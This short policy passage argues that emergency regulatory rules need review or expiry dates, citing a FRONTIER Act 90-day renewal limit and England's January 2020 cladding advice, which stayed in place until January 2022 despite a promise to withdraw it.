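Emergency rules need their own expiry or review dates. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit, with a new finding required for each renewal, is a good model for an order that stops one company's work. A general safety rule should stay in force, but the regulator should publish a decision every 90 days to keep, change or withdraw it. If England's cladding advice of January 2020 had come with that condition, the government would have had to defend it about every three months. The government promised in July 2021 to withdraw the advice but didn't do so until January 2022. It could hardly have justified keeping the advice at a review in October 2021.
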